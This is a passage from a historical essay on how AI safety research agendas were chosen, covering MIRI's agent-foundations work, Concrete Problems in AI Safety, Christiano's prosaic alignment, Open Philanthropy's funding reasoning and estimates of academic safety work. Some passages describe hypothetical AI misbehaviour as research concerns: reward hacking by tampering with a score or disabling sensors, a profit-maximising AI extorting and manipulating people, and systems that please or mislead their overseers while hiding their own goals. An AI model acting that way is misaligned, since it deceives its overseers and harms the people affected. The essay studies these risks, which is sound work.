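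Soares expected the dispute to be over the question he asked before applying the filters. He claimed that asking it would turn up problems whose solutions would make AI safer and more reliable whatever its architecture, and he spent the rest of the essay defending that claim. In a footnote, he mentioned a different starting question that other people favoured: if researchers could reliably predict what people would do, could they use that ability to build an aligned AI? Someone who began there could apply the same three filters and arrive at a different agenda, so the order matters for judging what drove the choice of theory.

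### A Jupiter-sized computer and a goal of diamond

Soares began his defence with the limits of testing. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design had none of the capacitors that human engineers rely on. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit would have failed in a room without that computer. Tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this unless someone had thought to include radio reception in the simulation. Soares concluded that extensive testing of a search process smarter than people was essential but not sufficient, and that designers also needed to understand why the process would find only acceptable solutions.

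He then described a deliberately easy version of the problem, in which you have a computer the size of Jupiter with access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories. You want it to make as much diamond as possible, and you don't mind what it takes apart to get the carbon. Diamond can even be defined exactly, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares's point was that nobody knew what program to write.

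By contrast, people did know how to solve computer vision with such a machine. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. The computer can treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It throws out the programs that conflict with the box's behavior so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and picks the answers they predict will score highest. This is a bounded version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. The same method handles conversation and, roughly, any reinforcement learning problem, in which a learner tries to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

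The box has to be indestructible because the method searches for the actions that lead to the highest score. If the computer could break the box open and set the score to its maximum, an exhaustive search would very probably find that plan.

Soares divided the diamond problem, which has no box or score, into modelling the world, predicting the results of different plans, and ranking the predicted futures by how much diamond they contained. The brute-force method runs into trouble at the modelling step because each of its hypotheses is an opaque program that produces predicted observations, and the computer has no way to find the carbon atoms inside one.

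Even if it could, its model of physics might change. A machine that starts with a model made of atoms may later replace it with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and would then have to recognise carbon in the new model. In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein call this ontology identification, the problem of finding what a goal refers to in a model that describes the world in other terms. Soares wanted a way to build multi-level world-models, which would link descriptions at different scales, as people do when they learn that rocks are made of atoms and atoms of smaller particles.

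A supervisor could instead press a reward button whenever the machine did something useful for making diamond, and programmers could mark the reward signal in the model by hand. Soares agreed that this was much easier, but said it provided no framework for an agent that had to learn on its own how to achieve a goal. He also thought good behaviour in a highly intelligent system would not always reduce to maximising a signal controlled by someone much less intelligent.

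Soares roughly divided open problems in AI into two kinds. People know how to solve the first kind in principle but need a practical solution. MIRI worked on the second kind, for which people couldn't write a working program even with unlimited computing power. Soares put most of the AI field in the first group, including deep learning, which he called a very powerful and exciting tool for problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force. He wrote that such problems mattered for making AI more capable but had lower priority for aligning it.

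Deep learning was therefore ruled out by the initial question, before crowding was considered. It might also have failed the uncrowded filter, since Soares noted that many researchers were already building tools to make neural networks more transparent and many more were working on their theory. The initial question would probably have ruled out robustness to adversarial examples too, though the essay doesn't discuss it. If the indestructible box also scored answers about altered photographs, an unlimited learner could learn to get them right. On this classification, a safety researcher could give robustness a low priority without predicting what academia would do.

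### Chess before chess computers

Soares's main example to explain why anyone should want a solution that no real computer could run was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must be a hoax. It did have a person hidden inside, but Poe's reasoning was partly that no machine could play chess. Poe wrote that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from another.

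In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards to find the best move. No computer can complete that search, and by Soares's count Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion, came 46 years after Shannon's paper. But practical chess programs use Shannon's concepts with shortcuts, and someone who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to write one. Soares thought people trying to build aligned AI in 2015 were in Poe's position.

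Soares made a similar case for probability theory. Hardly anyone tries to build a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but the theory helps engineers see when a practical system will work and when it will fail. Mathematicians had run into paradoxes for hundreds of years before Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave probability theory firm foundations. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before there were computers to apply it to. Soares inferred that people are bad at predicting technology decades ahead but fairly good at developing theory for it with enough effort. His list of successes leaves out theories that nobody found a use for, so it shows that early theory can be useful but gives little idea of how often it is.

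In one of Soares's examples, Hutter and Shane Legg had described how to solve any reinforcement learning problem in principle, and the founders of Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, later cited the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time had come to start work on general AI. Soares took this as support for getting the theory right before the practical work. It also shows theory encouraging people to build powerful AI, the danger that had led Bostrom to warn against some technical research. The agenda's requirement that tools be focused at least partly addressed that danger, but Soares's three filters no longer included the requirement.

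At the time, MIRI's research team had three people, far too few to work on every problem that passed the filters. Soares acknowledged this limit but said the approach could grow dramatically, because the question had already produced a very large number of problems.

### Objections in the comments

In a comment on LessWrong, Jacob Cannell objected that the essay reflected an old style of computer science that looks for exact solutions. Modern machine learning, he argued, is more like computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge new techniques by trying them out. He proposed testing safety experimentally, starting with a population of perhaps 100 childlike AIs and propagating the safest designs as the AIs became more intelligent.

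Another commenter replied to that proposal that researchers would need some way to show that a safety property found in a weak system would survive when the system gained more resources, and Soares endorsed this reply. Someone else added that an AI that depends on people has a reason to please them whatever its real goals are, so good behaviour in a hundred trials isn't a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Cannell answered that researchers could run the tests inside a simulated world and control what the AIs knew, so that the AIs wouldn't know they had creators to please.

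Soares denied that he was looking for exact solutions. He said he would accept a heavily statistical method for building multi-level world-models, and would be astonished if the answer were anything else. But he didn't accept that researchers must rely on rules of thumb whenever a problem is complicated. In the 1970s, the builders of expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could have made that argument about their own field. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and these replaced a class of improvised methods. Soares believed that AI still lacked other tools of that importance. Cannell replied that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that improvised systems had dominated most of the rest for decades, until neural networks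 began to displace them.

Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future, who had built a general AI, how it modelled the world. He strongly expected the programmer to show him an algorithm and explain how it came to build descriptions at several levels. He thought Cannell might instead expect the programmer not to know, and to have only a big neural net that had trained for a long time. The developers of today's leading language models would have to give an answer much closer to the second.

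Cannell also objected to the Jupiter-sized computer, suggesting that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder. It tempts people to extrapolate a model of the world far into the future, where the possibilities multiply until nobody can define a goal over them. Soares replied that you can always leave extra computing power unused, so at worst the problem gets no easier.

That is true, but Kaj Sotala, another commenter, pointed out that the assumption could still lead researchers to focus on the wrong problem. With unlimited computing power, AIXI can maintain a single true model of everything, down to the smallest particles. For a system like that, it seems urgent to know what happens when the true model turns out not to contain carbon atoms as basic objects. A real system has limited resources and would switch between coarse and detailed models as needed. It would have no single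 true model, and the problem becomes ensuring that the right arrangement of particles in the detailed model corresponds to "carbon" in the coarse one, while the system's goal continues to refer to carbon.

Sotala then challenged the claim that the problem was neglected. He argued that anyone who wanted to build any kind of general AI would need to solve this version of the problem, and that experimental machine learning looked like the best way to solve it. He therefore assumed that AI researchers would solve it in the course of their work, even if they weren't particularly concerned about risk. If he was right, the problem at the centre of Soares's essay failed the uncrowded filter. Jacob Steinhardt, who had made a similar argument about learning goals at the 2013 meeting, replied "+1". Soares answered Cannell twice but did not reply to Sotala.

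Soares could have accepted part of the objection. Any capable system needs coarse and detailed models that agree with each other, so developers had strong reason to work on that. But they could have solved that problem completely without working out how a goal about carbon could keep referring to carbon as the models changed. They had less reason to work on this second problem, because they could train a system on a reward signal without giving it such a goal. It matters most to someone who pictures advanced AI as a utility maximizer with a goal about the outside world.

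## 2016 to 2018: empirical programmes appear and a funder weighs the neglect of theory

Jacob Steinhardt, who had endorsed Sotala's objection, soon helped to write a list of safety problems for ordinary AI researchers to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) focused on problems that were ready for immediate experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems of the day. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei were two of its six authors, who came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei had also attended the 2013 meeting about MIRI's strategy.

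### Problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices. Its designers can cause accidents by choosing the wrong objective. If they reward the robot only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase to finish faster, which is a negative side effect. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking.

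Designers may also know what they want but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is doing it. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the office staff about every object it picks up. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight. Their last two problems concern learning. Safe exploration means trying new ways to mop without putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions unlike those in training. For example, a robot that learned to clean factory floors should not use the same harsh chemicals in an office.

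Some of these problems were easy to turn into experiments. A researcher could train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and test it on noisy or accented speech, to see whether its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Speech systems at the time were usually overconfident in their mistakes. Side effects were harder to turn into experiments. A designer could penalise the robot for every difference between the office now and the office when it started, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. It would be better to compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

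Amodei and colleagues found a sizable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking. They suggested that this was because a simple program in a simple environment has little around it to break, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit flaws in its reward in a dangerous way. If they were right, researchers had neglected these problems because they had rarely encountered them, and would encounter them more often as AI improved. Amodei and colleagues therefore had reason to expect ordinary research to take up these problems, whereas MIRI had expected it to go on ignoring the ones MIRI worked on.

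The division-of-labour argument would have left robustness to academics, but these safety researchers took it up themselves. They justified the choice by saying they expected practical work on modern systems to help against many risks, both near and distant. They also pointed out that one established community had formally verified the collision avoidance system for American aircraft but had done little on modern machine learning, where such proofs were often infeasible. MIRI had left program verification to others because the field was active, but an active field could still neglect the systems that came to matter most.

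### Alignment without new ideas about intelligence

Paul Christiano, another of the six authors, made a more ambitious case for starting from existing methods. In November 2016 he argued that the largest focus of alignment research should probably be "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. It would come from methods people already had, with more computing power and a great deal of tuning.

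Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance of this, above 10%, and a much higher chance if general AI arrived soon. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, because of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt had similarly argued that few people would have worked on safety by the time an early AI appeared. Neglect therefore played a part in Christiano's reasoning, but he applied it to the possibility that AI would arrive early. That led him towards machine learning, the most likely source of an early AI.

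Christiano expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can calculate. He imagined a system that ran a company and maximised its profit. The system might make cheaper widgets than any human firm, but it might also influence governments and extort or manipulate its rivals. The company's shareholders would benefit only as long as they kept control of the system's hardware or reward signal. Nobody knew how to write a reward for doing what people wanted. Developers could agree to use only weaker systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

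Muehlhauser had said in 2015 that research had to be theoretical because there were no concrete designs for human-level AI. Christiano answered, in effect, that there was now one candidate worth studying. Researchers didn't know its details, but he thought this mattered less than people supposed. If there were three possible designs, for example, and the most likely had a 50% chance, someone who prepared only for that one would be right half the time. Knowing the right design in advance could therefore at most double the value of the work.

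Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align prosaic AI, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because you have to rule out every possible attempt. He added that if MIRI was right, the world needed to know soon, because developers could not catch up on safety at the last minute and would have to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

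Christiano's programme, prosaic alignment, was largely conceptual in 2016. He admitted that for the approaches he had in mind, researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. The programme therefore differed from the practical engineering that the division of labour assigned to academics, and few people worked on it. A researcher who cared only about doing neglected theory could have chosen Christiano's programme as easily as MIRI's. To prefer agent foundations, the researcher also needed a view about what advanced AI would be like, or about whether anyone could make machine learning safe.

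### MIRI's second agenda

In May, a month before *Concrete Problems* appeared, MIRI (2016) also announced a new programme on machine learning. It would take up most of the time of half the team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, for at least a year. In its first agenda, MIRI had taken no position on when advanced AI would arrive or what it would look like. For the new programme, it asked what would happen if techniques similar to the machine learning of the time produced general AI. Recent progress in deep learning had suggested to MIRI that fairly simple methods could be very powerful.

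Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues surveyed eight research areas in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). One is how to make a system notice when its training leaves a question open. In MIRI's example, all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days. A classifier can't tell from these whether its job is to detect tanks or clouds, so it should ask somebody when it sees a tank in sunshine. Another area is how to make a system that writes stories also report what its human judge needs to know, such as whether it copied the plot. A third concerns concepts with odd edge cases. Someone who shows a machine 100 burritos and asks for more doesn't want tiny ones, even if they are cheaper to make and still count as burritos.

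All of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* except safe exploration had rough counterparts among these eight. But MIRI mainly wanted a better theoretical understanding of AI that carries out limited tasks. A MIRI staff member later explained that the agenda was never prosaic alignment in Christiano's sense. MIRI allowed for the possibility that advanced AI would descend from machine learning, and assumed that studying machine learning would be instructive, but still expected that aligning such AI would take deep new insights.

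MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compares the programmes by where each chose to begin. Agent foundations started with the long-term problems that people understood least, such as logical uncertainty, because these seemed likely to need the most work and solving them seemed likeliest to change how researchers saw the whole subject. *Concrete Problems* started with the long-term problems most applicable to present systems, because these were the easiest to connect with existing research. A researcher taking this approach might begin with a speech recogniser that estimates how reliable its transcriptions are. MIRI placed its new agenda between the two.

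Neither rule depends on predicting what other people will do. People tend to avoid what they don't understand, so the first rule will often lead to neglected problems, but some poorly understood problems, such as consciousness, attract many researchers. The second rule favours problems closely connected to mainstream research, although by the division-of-labour argument that connection should count against them, because it makes others more likely to take them up. MIRI counted the connection in favour of its new agenda, which it thought better suited to collaboration with machine learning researchers than its recent work on logical uncertainty.

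The new agenda didn't last long as a major programme. In August MIRI (2016) named five people who would work on it and forecast modest progress. Taylor and LaVictoire had left by the following summer, and MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) links a shift in research priorities to their departure and the arrival of four new full-time researchers. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that the institute had reduced its focus on the agenda. MIRI still thought the problems highly important, but had found work on them "less obviously tractable" than its other research.

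The timing of MIRI's retreat from the machine learning agenda is surprising. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, senior staff had come to think that general AI was more likely to arrive early. MIRI had designed the agenda to help most in that case, so this change of mind should have counted in the agenda's favour. MIRI did not say that academics or companies had made the work unnecessary. Staffing and tractability explain the retreat better than neglect does.

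### Dewey's case for theory, and his doubts

Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money theory deserved beside these alternatives. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led its technical AI safety work, published his assessment of highly reliable agent design, the core of MIRI's first agenda. This research included decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Open Philanthropy's staff had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it. Their drafts didn't capture MIRI's views very well and didn't persuade Dewey, so he used a simpler version of the case.

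The simple case begins with the claim that advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and that people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once they are capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to make the system's behaviour catastrophically different from what they intended. Researchers should therefore work out that account first. Dewey compared this to basic science, which had an outstanding record of finding important truths that nobody could have predicted. The case does not depend on how many people are doing the research.

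Dewey agreed with much of this. He found the existing theories unsatisfying in most of the ways MIRI did, and he thought people should be very worried about an advanced system that nobody could describe well enough to trust. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide that description.

MIRI wanted axioms that completely described some aspect of reasoning. Dewey had found no case in which such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, was the strongest example because it was so close to MIRI's work and had existed for years. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. A theory could also be true of a neural network without being useful. If a network predicts its next input, you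 might in principle be able to describe it as an approximation of an ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how it will fail.

The theory also had few advocates among AI researchers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy collected reviews of five MIRI papers from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and also asked its own technical advisors. The reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Open Philanthropy called this conclusion "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought versions of the research could be very valuable if pursued effectively. Some reviewers also found the work novel and impressive in several cases.

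Dewey took seriously the possibility that the reviewers were reacting to an unfamiliar style from a group outside academia, because he had seen something similar in philosophy. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. But he was relying there on a few philosophers who had examined the work closely, and he had no similar endorsement from AI researchers. The reviewers had also generally described the papers accurately and thoughtfully. Other MIRI ideas had found supporters, and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, were publishing on corrigibility and on how to specify values. AI researchers could evidently take an interest in MIRI's problems, which made their lack of interest in its theory of reasoning more informative.

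Dewey's third reservation was that another approach looked better. Developers might train AI directly to reason in ways that matched human examples or won human approval, an idea he took largely from Christiano's writing. If people could approve each step of the reasoning, a harmful decision could only come from a series of steps they had approved. Even with a rough picture of human judgement, the system would recognise that people don't want it to kill them and that it should ask when it is unsure. Dewey also hoped that researchers could make systems recognise unfamiliar situations and act more cautiously in them.

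He expected this approach to reveal a need for theory if there was one. If ignorance about reasoning caused many unforeseen problems, some should appear in weaker systems, where researchers who cared about alignment could notice them. He conceded that some failures would appear only once systems were already powerful, and that the warnings might come too late or be too hard to interpret. Very little work existed on training AI to reason like people, and building safe superhuman AI this way might turn out to be much harder than building it with formal rules. His reliance on early warnings resembles Ord's case for waiting and conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that later researchers could not make up for lost years.

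Dewey turned these judgements into rough probabilities. He thought that if MIRI's theory reached a high level of maturity and researchers did relatively little other alignment work, there was about a 20% chance that the theory would significantly help people to build aligned AI. He reduced this to about 10%, the figure he used for decisions, to allow for a reasonable amount of other alignment research. The halving implies that if mature theory would have helped when there was little other research, there was an even chance that more of that research would make it unnecessary.

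Dewey's 10% estimate would have been lower if he had not respected the people at MIRI. He considered them thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about risks from AI. Some of them were much more optimistic than he was, and he thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth. The estimate therefore reflects both his judgement of the arguments and the possibility that he had misjudged them.

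### What low replaceability was worth

Dewey couldn't decide how much to spend from the 10% figure alone, so he considered three other factors too. One was replaceability. AI researchers and other funders seemed much more likely to neglect agent design than other alignment work, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a real difference if agent design turned out to help.

Dewey gave no number for replaceability, but an example with invented numbers shows why it could matter so much. Suppose theory has a 10% chance of mattering, and 90% of it would not happen without the funder. Other safety work has a 50% chance of mattering, but only 10% of it depends on the funder. If success is worth the same in both cases, the expected contribution is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for theory and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the other work, so theory is the better use of money even though it is less likely to matter.

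The result depends heavily on the forecast of what academics and companies will do. If 20% of the other safety work would not happen without the funder, that work is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is more than theory is worth. A small error in the forecast can therefore reverse the choice, even if the estimate of theory's prospects is right.

Field-building was a bigger factor for Dewey. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Theory did much less for this, because few AI researchers wanted to work on it. Field-building can be added to the example with two more invented values:

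| | Theory | Other safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mattering | 10% | 50% |
| Share that would not happen otherwise | 90% | 10% |
| Expected direct contribution | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Value of the people it brings into the field | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Theory still makes the larger direct contribution, but other technical work is now slightly better overall. Dewey also came to prefer the other technical work and was significantly more enthusiastic about funding it.

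The last factor favoured theory again, because MIRI could expand its research as soon as it had more money, whereas other technical safety grants had taken a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well as money. Dewey concluded that low replaceability and a 10% chance of being useful were enough to make him excited about supporting at least some theory. He wanted enough theory research to keep producing evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to discover it. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

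Few AI researchers cared for the theory, which affected Dewey's assessment in three ways. It made him think the theory was less likely to be any good, it lowered the theory's value for building a field, and it raised the value of funding the theory, because nobody else would. A neglect argument that includes only the last effect makes the theory look much better than it did to Dewey.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI was $500,000 for one year. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announces a grant of $3.75 million over three years, awarded in October 2017, or two and a half times as much per year. Nick Beckstead, not Dewey, investigated the later grant.

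### Soares defends the work as useful

In the comments, Soares called Dewey's simple case a decent summary but disagreed with its emphasis on small mistakes that lead to catastrophe. He didn't think developers had to prove an AI safe or remove every bug, and he expected most serious flaws merely to stop the system from working. If a safety-conscious team failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that it never got general AI to work, or that it could easily see its AI had the wrong aims but couldn't work out a fix in a reasonable time.

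He thought some early design choices could make a system extremely hard to align. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. Decades later, this choice was still a major source of security flaws. The example shows how much harm an early choice can do, but it is weaker evidence that theoretical work is needed. Storing the length was a known alternative, so the designers needed more foresight about how people would use the language rather than a new theory of computation.

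Soares gave logical uncertainty as an example of how MIRI chose its problems. Any system that reasons about the physical world has to cope with facts it has not observed and consequences it has not yet worked out, and people who understood both kinds of uncertainty would be better able to direct its thinking. MIRI didn't have in mind a particular disaster that would follow if developers failed to understand logical uncertainty. Dewey found this hard to reconcile with Soares's remark that MIRI often concentrated on failures that were easy to foresee. MIRI's side answered that it did expect particular kinds of failure, such as a system with reasons to mislead its programmers, but that basic theory should help with many of them at once and that a theoretical problem usually didn't correspond neatly to a single failure.

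Soares also thought AIXI had limited influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, so it added little for people who knew the parts. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better showed what basic theory could do. He also expected developers to find it particularly hard to work out how to direct an AI's reasoning late in a project. This was his main disagreement with Dewey over timing. If Soares was right, researchers who waited for weaker systems to reveal the need for theory would have too little time to develop it.

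Dewey had offered MIRI the argument that its work could be justified even if its theory was unlikely to succeed, because hardly anyone else would do it. Soares did not use this argument, and the strength of his reply does not depend on how many other people were studying logical uncertainty.

Later defences of the theory are similar. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) collected four from published work, online discussions and conversations with experts, and none of them argues from neglect. The most modest is that the research teaches people something useful about safety. The second is that it makes them less confused about agents, and that they have no hope of aligning AI otherwise. The other two are stronger versions of the second. One holds that a precise theory would let people build a safe agent from the ground up, and the other that it would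 let them predict the behaviour of any agent, including one somebody else built by opaque methods.

A commenter on an earlier version of Rice's list did propose one. Let R1 be all the research that mainstream AI researchers will have completed by the time they create general AI, and let R2 be the smallest amount of further research needed to align it. Under this proposal, safety researchers should look for problems in R2 that they can start on now, and prefer those that help with the rest of R2 and don't speed up general AI. This is the clearest form of the division-of-labour argument. By this standard, agent design could be the best choice even if it isn't enough for safety by itself. But you can place a problem in R2 only if you already believe that alignment requires solving it, and Soares and Dewey disagreed about that.

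The argument from neglect seems to have appealed more to people deciding whether to support MIRI than to MIRI's own researchers. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a guide for donors, introduced MIRI as a group working on mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. Donors choosing between organisations naturally ask first what difference a gift will make. MIRI's researchers, who had to decide what to think about each day, talked mostly about what they needed to understand.

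### An alternative to gradient descent

*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018), published that November, described a third line of research that MIRI had begun to develop alongside agent foundations. The new work involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, with much of the code in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to mathematical logic. Engineers from a variety of backgrounds could now contribute, whereas before MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI later said these engineering-heavy projects were its primary focus from 2017 to 2020.

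One of MIRI's aims was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure deep learning uses to reduce a network's errors. Gradient descent works on an enormous range of problems, but the finished network may be almost impossible to understand. MIRI wanted a method that was as broadly applicable but that people could understand and align from the start. It did not have to be as fast or as easy to use, and Soares warned that it would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

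Soares called the purpose of both the old and the new research "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten he was confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By 20 he no longer was, because he could learn the clearer concepts that later mathematicians had developed. He thought people were still confused in this way about what it means to aim an AI at a goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control and pursue their own aims. Similarly, gradient descent could produce an AI with internal goals very different from the ones its developers had trained it for.

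For the same reason, MIRI wasn't trying to improve the robustness scores of existing systems. He thought that even major progress on them would leave an advanced AI built on similar principles too opaque to align. He did not say that academics would take care of robustness. If he was right about opacity, MIRI should have avoided this work even if nobody else was doing it. If he was wrong, an accurate forecast about academia would not have justified the decision, at least for anyone who thought that safety needed both robustness work and MIRI's own research.

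MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that a successful theory might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI, and he found that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to think about publishing. He accepted that outsiders working on the same problems would lose useful insights, that some might duplicate MIRI's work, and that donors would find MIRI harder to judge. One benefit of working on a neglected subject is that the first people there can show others whether it is worth joining, and secrecy made this harder.

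Soares did appeal to comparative advantage in the update, but he was comparing research with outreach. He believed that most activity motivated by concern about advanced AI was aimed at influencing people or building up the field. He thought MIRI had a comparative advantage in working directly on the central problems and could do more that way. He expected progress to be serial, with some confusions resolved only after others, and thought small groups had often made this kind of progress.

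Soares counted some technical research as outreach. He wrote that many people chose technical problems with the stated goal of strengthening the field and drawing others in. Dewey had said that Open Philanthropy's technical grants were valuable mainly because they served that goal. Dewey thought the field needed more people who understood both machine learning and safety, while Soares thought too few of the people already in it were working directly on alignment.

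However, his comparison didn't divide theory from machine learning. He gave Christiano as his example of someone outside MIRI who was also working directly on the central problems. Christiano was by then at OpenAI and had spent the previous two years arguing that researchers should try to align AI built with existing methods.

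## 2019 to 2022: counting the safety work done outside the safety field

In 2018 the researcher Seb Farquhar estimated total spending on AI safety at $9.09 million. According to a footnote, this figure left out everyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. Farquhar had counted direct effort, meaning work aimed at the problem, but not this indirect effort.

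Whether indirect effort belongs in the count depends on how safety research is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a definition by aim, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find this definition simple and appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, defined AI safety by effect, as anything that helps solve the problem of controlling very advanced AI. Suppose a university engineer who never thinks about advanced AI trains a speech recogniser to cope with background noise. This work would count as safety research only under Leech's definition, and only if the technique later helped make a dangerous system reliable.

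Figures like Farquhar's had helped convince Leech that AI safety was the best thing to work on, but he came to think those figures were too low.

### Ninety thousand academics and a discount

Leech started from a rough estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. To find the share of their work that was relevant to safety, he used this formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

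- SR is the share of academic AI work that is relevant to controlling advanced AI.
- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, meaning what systems can do.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

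The first product covers people who incidentally help with safety while trying to make AI more capable. In the comments on his post, Leech gave an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Nobody will sell a house-cleaning robot that rips open cushions to get at the dust inside, so its makers have to solve a small alignment problem first. The second product covers people who already work on the safety of existing systems.

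Both products include SL, so both depend on whether work on existing systems will help with advanced ones. Leech assumed only that some of it would. He also used Andrew Critch and David Krueger's argument that AI could become unstoppable, and so threaten humanity's survival, without reaching human level. If so, the dangerous systems might be closer to existing ones than many safety researchers supposed.

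As an invented example, let C be 0.8, S 0.02, CS 0.05 and SL 0.1. The first product is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.004 and the second is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so 0.6% of academic AI work is relevant. In a field of 90,000 people, that amounts to 540 people, two-thirds of them from capabilities research.

Leech assumed that these people's work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed at advanced AI, which reduces the 540 to the equivalent of 108 dedicated safety researchers. A review of the dedicated field's publications in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. On these inputs, academics who mostly weren't thinking about advanced AI contributed about as much to safety as the dedicated field did.

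That result depends on the discount. One commenter thought that somebody's work on a relevant topic might be only 10% less useful if they didn't know that AI might threaten humanity's survival, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. With a 10% discount, the 540 academics are worth 486 dedicated researchers, more than four times the size of the dedicated field. With a 98% discount, they are worth about 11, a tenth of the field. SL matters just as much, since lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 and keeping the 80% discount also gives about 11. A sceptic who thinks academic work rarely transfers could lower SL or raise the discount, but doing both would count the same doubt twice.

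Leech considered 80% a harsh discount. He accepted that academics face a lot of paperwork and pressure to publish quickly and conform. But they also have experienced supervisors, influence over students and policy, and access to government money, and he left all these out to keep his estimate low. *The role of academia in AI safety* defends universities on similar grounds, arguing that publishing gives researchers the tight feedback they need and academia gives them mentors.

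A single discount also doesn't show how much research can vary in usefulness. A commenter on a later post, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, predicted that most academic safety work would do little to prevent extinction, but that 0.05% of it could be critical because academia is so large. If a few papers provide most of the value, you can't learn much from an average about whether academics will produce them.

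To check the model, Leech looked for academic work that had already helped. His examples include AIXI (2000), Gödel machines (2003), which rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. These examples are a problem for the division-of-labour argument because they are theory. Gödel machines deal with verified self-improvement, one of MIRI's central subjects, and MIRI had used AIXI to explain its own problems. Academics had produced some of the theory that agent foundations built on, even if few of them went on to work on the questions MIRI cared about.

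### What the replies disputed

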